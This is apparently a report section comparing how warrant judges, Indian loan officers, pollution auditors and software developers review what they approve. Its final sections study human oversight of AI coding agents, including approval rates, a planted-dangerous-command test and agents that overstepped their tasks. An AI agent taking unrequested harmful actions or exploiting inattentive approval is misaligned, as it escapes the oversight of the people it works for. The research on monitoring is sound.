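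### Grave harm to others, little cost to the judge

In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. She was not a suspect in their investigation. The judge who approved the search had reportedly signed five such warrants within 12 minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied to get the warrant, which even a careful reader can miss. But according to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the application also contained little or no evidence to justify entering without warning, and a judge could have noticed that. Between 2010 and 2016, at least 81 civilians and 13 officers died in forced-entry raids in the United States. Far more often, searches damage property or expose people's private lives.

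The judge bears almost none of this harm. Judicial immunity protects her from lawsuits over her decision, and people who seek damages mainly sue the police or the city. A trial court can suppress the evidence, which stops prosecutors from using it, but this penalises the prosecution, not the judge. Suppression is also rare. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants asked courts to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. Courts can also admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

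The approving judge usually doesn't find out whether the search produced anything, and she may never learn that another judge has suppressed the evidence. Voters are unlikely to punish her for approving a bad warrant, since few would hear about it. Utah's judges face periodic elections without an opponent and almost always keep their seats.

Refusing a warrant immediately makes a little more work for a judge, who must give a reason and may soon have to read the application again. Delay can also destroy evidence, such as the alcohol in a driver's blood. Judges on warrant duty also handle bail decisions, protective orders and first court appearances, often at night. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a judge may also want to stay on good terms with officers she will meet again, though they did not measure this.

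Under the threshold rule, even such small costs could change a judge's decision. If a wrong approval does 100 units of harm and a wrong refusal does 50, as in the bail example, she should refuse when the chance that the search is unjustified exceeds 33%. If she personally feels only two of the 100 units but five of the 50, she will refuse only when that chance exceeds 71%. The same imbalance gives her little selfish reason to look for flaws in the application. The officer's oath also partly protects her from blame if his account later proves false.

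Many of Utah's judges clearly do more than self-interest requires. In the district with the widest gap, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, though all had the same immunity. Former prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve applications, perhaps because they had seen how warrants fail. Habits and professional standards therefore seem to matter a good deal even when the personal consequences are slight.

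The study can't show what greater accountability would change, because every judge worked with much the same legal protection and the same lack of feedback. Heavy workloads could also produce quick reviews, and would still do so if judges became easier to punish.

### Audits and written reasons

de Figueiredo and colleagues propose random audits, in which a second judge would review all of a colleague's decisions over an hour, or a group that included prosecutors and defence lawyers would discuss a sample of past ones. These would resemble the back-checks that researchers have used with pollution auditors. The researchers also want judges to see their own review times and learn what their searches found. Judges they spoke to were shocked that any review could take less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that most overestimate how long they spend.

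Other proposals would change who reviews warrant applications. States could require prosecutors to check the most serious ones, pay for more judges or specialised ones, or have a panel decide on requests to search without warning. The researchers doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help, since a judge could leave the application open without reading it.

They base the case for audits mainly on research into taxpayers, so it is untested for warrants. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that Utah's courts opposed an earlier proposal about warrant review, arguing that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights. But such evidence would be hard to find without regular checks of approved warrants.

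In Utah's system, judges must give a reason only when they refuse a warrant, which makes approving easier. Requiring a reason for approvals too would remove that difference, and a judge who had to explain why the facts justified seizing a phone might notice that the application named no owner. But she could also copy the officer's explanation, as judges already seem to do with the wording of many warrants. The researchers do not propose requiring reasons for approvals, and their study provides no evidence on whether it would help.

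## Loan officers and pollution auditors paid in different ways

Utah's judges gain or lose almost nothing personally when they approve a warrant, and researchers could not make some of them lose more. Two experiments in India changed what professional reviewers stood to gain or lose. One varied how bank loan officers earned bonuses for judging applications. The other changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors who report on factories' pollution. In both experiments, researchers assigned the arrangements at random and had a separate record of which loans or factories were bad.

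### Three ways to pay a loan officer

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper had 206 loan officers from Indian banks judge real applications for small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had later fallen at least 60 days behind on their payments. The officers saw only what the lender had known at the time, such as the business's accounts and a report on a visit to its premises. They never met the borrowers, but Indian banks often approve small loans this way.

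Each session contained six applications: four for loans that borrowers repaid, one for a loan that went bad, and one the lender had refused. The officers didn't know these proportions. Cole and colleagues randomly chose how to pay the officers in each session, and set the amounts so that officers earned an average of about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage of 125 rupees ($2.50) per session.

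Under *volume pay*, an officer earned 20 rupees for every loan she approved and nothing for refusing one. Under *weak performance pay*, she earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one, and 10 for refusing any loan. Under *strong performance pay*, she earned 50 for approving a good loan, lost 100 for approving a bad one, and earned nothing for refusing. The table shows her pay in rupees for one good and one bad application.

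| What she does | Volume | Weak performance | Strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 40 | 20 | −50 |
| Approves only the good one | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Approves only the bad one | 20 | 10 | −100 |
| Refuses both | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Under volume pay, a loan officer who can tell a good loan from a bad one earns 20 rupees less if she refuses the bad loan than if she approves both. Refusing the bad loan earns her 10 rupees more than approving both under weak performance pay, and 100 rupees more under strong performance pay.

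Strong performance pay also lowers the chance of default at which a loan officer should refuse a loan. Under weak performance pay, approving a loan that defaults and refusing one that would have been repaid each cost her 10 rupees compared with the right decision, so she should refuse when the chance of default is above 50%. Under strong performance pay, the first mistake costs her 100 rupees and the second 50, so the threshold falls to 33%. She might therefore approve fewer bad loans because she reads the applications more carefully, or only because she is more willing to refuse.

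### More reading, and somewhat fewer bad loans

Officers opened an average of about five of the ten sections in each file under weak performance pay, and about 0.4 more under strong performance pay. In half of the sessions, Cole and colleagues gave officers some money and charged them 3 rupees each for most of the sections they opened. Officers then spent about 2 rupees per application under weak performance pay, and 0.8 to 1.2 rupees more under strong performance pay. The researchers describe this increase as 0.8 to 1.2 sections, but one of their tables lists the same figures as money spent and the increase as about a third of a section.

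The next table gives the unadjusted results for bonuses paid immediately.

| | Volume | Weak performance | Strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved | 87% | 78% | 75% |
| Bad loans refused | 19% | 28% | 39% |
| Lender's refusals also refused | 29% | 51% | 48% |
| All decisions correct | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $648 | $693 | $801 |

Officers on volume pay approved more applications of every kind, so they made fewer mistakes on good loans and more on the rest. The share of correct decisions hardly changed because four of the six applications in each session were for good loans.

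With strong performance pay, officers approved 11 percentage points fewer of the bad loans, and they seem to have become better at telling bad loans from good ones, not just more willing to refuse them. Detection ability (d′), calculated from the error rates, was about 0.2 under weak performance pay and 0.4 under strong performance pay. If it had stayed at 0.2, officers who refused 39% of the bad loans would also have refused about 32% of the good ones, but they refused 25%.

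However, the improvement shrinks to six points and could be due to chance when the analysis compares the same officers and the same applications. It also disappears if all applications the lender had refused count as flawed, as they apparently did in the bonus scheme. Detection ability is then about 0.5 under both kinds of performance pay. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes by the lender, so it is unclear whether they should count as flawed.

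Even a d′ of 0.5 is very low for experienced professionals. Dutch radiologists in ordinary screening had a d′ of about 2.8. The loan files contained useful information, since borrowers who defaulted tended to have younger businesses and lower revenue, but much of what determines whether a shop can repay its loan happens after the officer reads the file. Officers showed no sign of improving over the sessions. Like the high pay in Nairobi, the bonus increased people's effort without improving their skill.

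A small improvement can still be worth having when mistakes are expensive. Strong performance pay raised the bank's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or 2% to 3% of the median loan, for bonuses of about a dollar. The higher estimate is statistically significant at the usual level, and the lower one narrowly misses it. There is weaker evidence that profit also rose per application read, a measure that matters more to a bank short of customers.

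Volume pay raised the approval rate by about eight percentage points but had no clear effect on profit across all sessions. In the sessions where officers had to pay for information, it reduced profit by $166 per approved loan. Borrowers paid annual interest of 15% to 30%, so approving almost everyone harmed this lender less than it would harm an office that approves buildings. Cole and colleagues also cite Agarwal and Ben-David's study of a US bank that changed how it paid its loan officers. Volume pay led to riskier lending there too, and the bank's loans performed worse.

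### What pay did not explain

Under volume pay, the officers refused 16% of applications, giving up 20 rupees each time, and they read about as much as they did under weak performance pay. An officer who cared only about her bonus would have approved every application without opening the file.

Cole and colleagues think officers wanted to be seen as competent. Older officers, who had less of their careers ahead of them, read less. Officers from private banks, where promotion may depend more on performance, read more. These are correlations, and older officers may just need to read less. An officer at the 75th percentile opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, a bigger difference than any pay scheme produced.

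Volume pay may also have affected how risky the loans seemed to officers. Officers gave each application a credit score that had no effect on their pay, and those on volume pay gave scores about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Cole and colleagues suggest that these officers may have wanted to believe in the loans they were about to approve. But the difference is only marginally significant and disappears when the analysis compares the same officers and applications, so it is weak evidence that pay distorts judgment.

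### Bonuses that arrive three months later

Cole and colleagues could pay loan officers at the end of a session because they already knew what had happened to the loans. A bank that rewards repayment has to wait for the outcome. Most defaults in these data occurred within five months, whereas a weak beam in a building may not fail for decades.

In some sessions the researchers therefore paid the same bonuses 90 days later. With the delay, strong performance pay no longer had an effect on reading, and officers spent no more on information than they did under weak performance pay with immediate bonuses. The researchers conclude that delay also dramatically reduces profitability, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Strong performance pay raised the profit on each approved loan by $40 when the bonus was immediate and lowered it by $60 when the bonus was delayed, and a difference of that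 size could easily be due to chance.

Officers who discounted a reward so heavily when it was delayed by only three months may have doubted that they would ever collect it, or needed the money sooner. Either way, a penalty that might follow an inquiry ten years from now should have even less effect on how carefully an official reads a plan today.

Officers also had little to lose. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from taking officers' own money, so an officer whose penalties exceeded her bonuses normally went home without a bonus. In some sessions, the researchers gave officers 200 rupees at the start, enough to cover the worst possible result, and let them lose it. These officers read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans than under ordinary strong performance pay, but neither difference was statistically significant, and profit did not clearly change. This partly fills the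 gap on losses left by Camerer and Hogarth, although losing a gift of 200 rupees is very different from losing a job.

### Auditors who depended on the factories they audited

Unlike a loan officer, who has to predict whether someone will repay, a pollution auditor can measure what comes out of a chimney. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor take samples three times a year and report the results to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so auditors could expect to lose clients if they reported violations and gain them if they were known to be lenient.

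The regulator could already punish false reports heavily, by striking off the auditor and cancelling the auditor's reports for other factories. But it considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review, so an auditor was unlikely to be caught. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while taking and analysing all the samples at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have been doing all the work.

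Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of these factories, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew these back-checks could happen, but not when.

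In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The 50% of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next 25% earned 40,000 and the least accurate 25% earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late that year, the engineering colleges also checked some factories that were still choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors did not expect the checks, and the results did not affect their pay. The table, calculated from the researchers' estimates, compares the two arrangements across eight pollutants.

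| Readings within the legal limit | Factory chooses and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors whom the factories had chosen reported violations in 15% of cases, while back-checks found them in 44%, so these auditors reported at most about a third of the readings that broke the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement reported up to 86% of such readings.

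Auditors seem to have produced the old pattern by making up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Carelessness can't explain it. For smoke and dust, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors also seldom reported very low readings, although some factories were very clean.

Lack of ability can't explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. At factories under the new arrangement, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit than at factories under the old one. They evidently knew how to find and report violations, and did so when they no longer risked losing a client over it.

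The main difference from the loan experiment is that the Gujarat auditors could get a clear answer once they made the effort. They needed the money to take a sample and a reason to write down the result. Effort was also part of the problem for the loan officers, but even with strong performance pay they had to guess from a file, and their guesses could improve only a little.

### Did the factories pollute less?

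About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

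The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which polluted less but stayed above the limit. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for very high readings, so accurate reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the factory's power cut off in over 70% of cases. When they found less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

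The researchers estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The pollution result is still valuable because it shows an effect beyond the auditors' own work. Their better reports would have changed little if the regulator had continued to ignore them.

### Which of the changes did the work?

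Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, a higher fee, payment from a common pool and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the money and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

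The bonus for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the new arrangement, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new arrangement jumped 0.26 standard deviations above what earlier trends would predict, while it stayed flat at the other factories. Duflo and colleagues infer that the bonus made auditors more accurate.

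But other things changed along with the bonus. The researchers had just shown each auditor how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, so auditors learned how they had done as well as what they could earn. The researchers also reallocated the factories among auditors. The jump is in reported pollution rather than measured accuracy, because back-checks at factories under the old arrangement began only at the end of the second year. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, when accuracy had no effect on their fee, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

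The back-checks may also have had an effect on their own. When the colleges began checking factories under the old arrangement, audit firms became more accurate at similar factories if one of theirs had recently been checked. The factories still chose and paid these firms, so the most likely reason is that the auditors realised their work might be checked. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and they did not choose all of the checked factories at random.

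If the back-checks caused much of the improvement in auditors' reports, a reviewer may respond more to the chance that someone will discover a false approval than to the size of the penalty. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licences, a far heavier penalty than a smaller fee. Suppose a false report would cost an auditor 500,000 rupees in lost business, but the regulator discovers only one in a thousand. The expected penalty is 500 rupees, less than the saving from skipping a single visit. A penalty of 17,500 rupees, the gap between the highest and lowest fees in the experiment, with a one-in-five chance of discovery gives an expected penalty of 3,500 rupees. The example shows how a severe penalty can have little effect when discovery is unlikely, though the first two figures are invented and the real bonus depended on an auditor's average accuracy, not on a single false report.

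### Finding out whether the approval was right

Both schemes required a way to learn whether a reviewer had been right. The bank waited for borrowers to repay or default, and the researchers in Gujarat sent someone to measure the pollution again.

Repayment records don't show what would have happened to loans a bank refused. Cole and colleagues could count false alarms, or refusals of sound loans, only because their officers were judging loans that another lender had already made. Strong performance pay partly compensates for this gap, because an officer who refuses a sound loan loses the 50 rupees she would have earned on it, even though nobody finds out that it was sound. If a bank only punished defaults, she would have a reason to refuse every loan.

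Loan outcomes also depend on luck, so an officer needs to make many decisions before her record is good evidence of her judgment. A back-check compares a pollution auditor's reading with another taken at the same chimney a few days later. Emissions vary from day to day, but a back-check still tests the auditor's work much more directly than loan outcomes test the officer's judgment, and the result comes in time to affect the auditor's next payment.

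A back-check works only if the second reviewer can find the right answer. An engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, and so would make a good back-checker for a building official. A second loan officer who read the same file and had the same modest ability to spot a bad loan would add little beyond another opinion. The second reviewer also has to stay independent. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss.

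India's national rules for environmental auditing, issued in August 2025, include some of the Gujarat design. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for certified auditors and random assignment. A legal commentary, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, random assignment will achieve little unless the fee covers the cost of sampling and someone checks the readings.

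## Software developers who approve AI-written code and actions at work

Researchers who study software developers at work can rarely measure the same thing twice, as the engineers who back-checked Gujarat's auditors could when they returned to the same chimney. These researchers mostly use later problems to find flaws that reviewers missed, or look for signs of how closely people checked.

Developers now approve both code changes and the actions of AI agents every day. A developer who has finished a change, often with an AI's help, submits it as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before someone merges it. A coding agent may also stop and ask its user for permission to run a command, delete a file or go online. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data or expose a password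 without leaving any trace in the code, so a colleague who reviews the finished change can't catch the mistake.

Several people may share responsibility for a bad code change. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), the person accountable for AI-written code may be whoever prompted the AI, whoever submitted the change or the project's maintainer. The user who allowed a bad action is more clearly responsible for it, since usually nobody else saw the request. But only 20% of the 203 developers in Wu's survey said they log or audit what their agents do, so an inquiry might have little evidence.

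### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

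The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many requests as before. This figure includes unmerged requests and covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. On the company's own measure, output rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use itself raised a developer's output by a smaller factor, 1.46.

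| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a request (lines changed) | 35 | 61 |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half. For every 100 requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310, so the number without a written comment from a reviewer quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

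The records don't show why a reviewer approved a change without comment. She may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or she may have relied on the automated review, which gives her some protection from blame if the change later fails.

Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

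Data from open-source projects also suggest that code review has become less thorough in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects used in AI research. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes may also contain AI-written code that nobody could trace.

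*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a record. Other results suggest that AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

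### Why steady reverts don't show steady reviewing

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can *revert* it, or undo it with another pull request. At He's company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that reviewers caught as many flaws as before.

The number of reverts depends on how many flawed changes people submit, how many of those reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones someone later finds and undoes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are flawed and reviewers catch half, so 50 get through. If better AI models and automated checks reduce the flawed changes that reach reviewers to 70, and reviewers catch only 20 of those, 50 still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers' catch rate had fallen from 50% to 29%.

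Reverts also come some time after the changes they undo. The share of AI-written requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so a security hole from that period could easily have remained undiscovered. When output is growing quickly, reverts of earlier changes make up a smaller share of the current total.

Developers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. Some of these fixes may have been for old bugs, and AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

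The researchers therefore checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes had to fix more bugs soon afterwards. These developers submitted more fixes in the same part of the code, but their new features increased by almost as much. The researchers acknowledge that the test is coarse. It counts only fixes by the same author within two weeks, and authors submitted a fix within a week of about 45% of all merged requests anyway, so a modest rise in fixes for newly missed flaws would be hard to detect.

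The merge rate is even less informative. If reviewers approved everything unread, it would be close to 100%.

### What a production target does to a reviewer's costs

The company's target counted the changes an engineer wrote and not those she approved, so it rewarded approval less directly than the Indian loan officers' volume pay did. It could still discourage careful review, because reviewing a colleague's code takes time away from writing her own, and the colleague, who has the same target, is waiting for her answer. Everyone notices the delay immediately, but a flaw she misses may surface months later as somebody else's problem, or never.

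Suppose a careful review takes half an hour longer than a glance and finds a serious flaw in one change out of 20. Catching one flaw then takes ten extra hours. If that flaw would have taken up 40 hours of the company's time, careful review saves the company 30 hours. But if the reviewer would have spent only four of those 40 hours herself, she loses six hours of her own time by being careful, and a target for her own output makes each of those hours more valuable to her.

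He's data are compatible with this pressure but can't show that the target caused it, because the whole company received the target at once, leaving no comparison group. Output rose by only about 10% with the announcement and grew mainly as developers gained experience with AI. The amount of new code could have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target.

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem more likely to have spread the same amount of attention over more code than to have lost interest in finding flaws. If so, holding them accountable for the flaws they miss might mainly make changes wait longer for review. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. Late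 in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, which left no individual reviewer to hold accountable.

### Approving 97% of an agent's requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests for individual actions and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the announcement promotes an automated check that replaces most of the requests.

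As with search warrants, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for software developers were irreversible. The estimate comes from an AI model's ratings, covers many products besides Claude Code, and counts harmless irreversible actions, such as sending an ordinary email to a customer. But if dangerous requests were equally rare in Claude Code, 1,000 requests would contain eight of them. Users would refuse 30 of the 1,000, and those 30 could include all eight or none. The higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach.

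Many users have stopped answering requests one by one. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They may therefore interrupt more to steer the work than to catch dangerous actions.

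Reading a request carefully doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about what agents had done with users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 they had approved a request that contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A heavier penalty would help only if it made the user open the script and she could understand it.

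### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic also reports a test in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

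Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either, so the result doesn't measure detection ability. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse all requests, their d′ would be about 0.8, far below the Dutch radiologists' 2.8. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Long runs of harmless requests may have made them less attentive or less ready to refuse. But if the dangerous command's position in the session wasn't random, testers who approve quickly may have been more likely to see it late.

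The objection that participants have nothing to lose applies to this test, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study. A bad command could not have destroyed their own work or their employer's.

Anthropic's data from real work also include harmful actions that got past manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison is weak evidence about which mode is safer. Comparing these users with the testers would also require the share of dangerous requests that users refused, which these figures don't show.

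### More at stake, but not always more care

Developers say they pay more attention when an action could do more damage. In a survey of 107 practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. About 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. But 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approve by default.

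Wu's survey included 65 people who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Yet for six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

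The two surveys are compatible if each developer checks the riskiest requests most closely, while developers on dangerous systems approve more freely overall than other developers do. They may, for example, receive more requests or work in isolated test environments where mistakes do little harm. In Salerno's survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. Developers in safety-critical work may also just be more candid about their habits. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and neither measured whether anyone caught a flaw.

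Among developers who said they carefully review most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one kind of AI action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. If a general sense of responsibility for their work made developers careful, the gap would probably be larger.

No study has turned up in which researchers held a random subset of working developers accountable for approving AI-written code or agents' actions. Related experiments varied other things. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites one in which 385 developers judged code changes labelled as the work of a human or an AI. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task, and the experiment varied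 how they gave permission. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

It is therefore unknown whether the testers' 13.6% would rise if their own company's data were at risk, or if they expected to explain each approval to a manager. It is also unknown whether any rise would come from better detection or from refusing more commands of every kind. A company could find out with a trial like the one suggested for radiologists, by showing its own developers a few dangerous commands that don't run and some that look odd but are safe.
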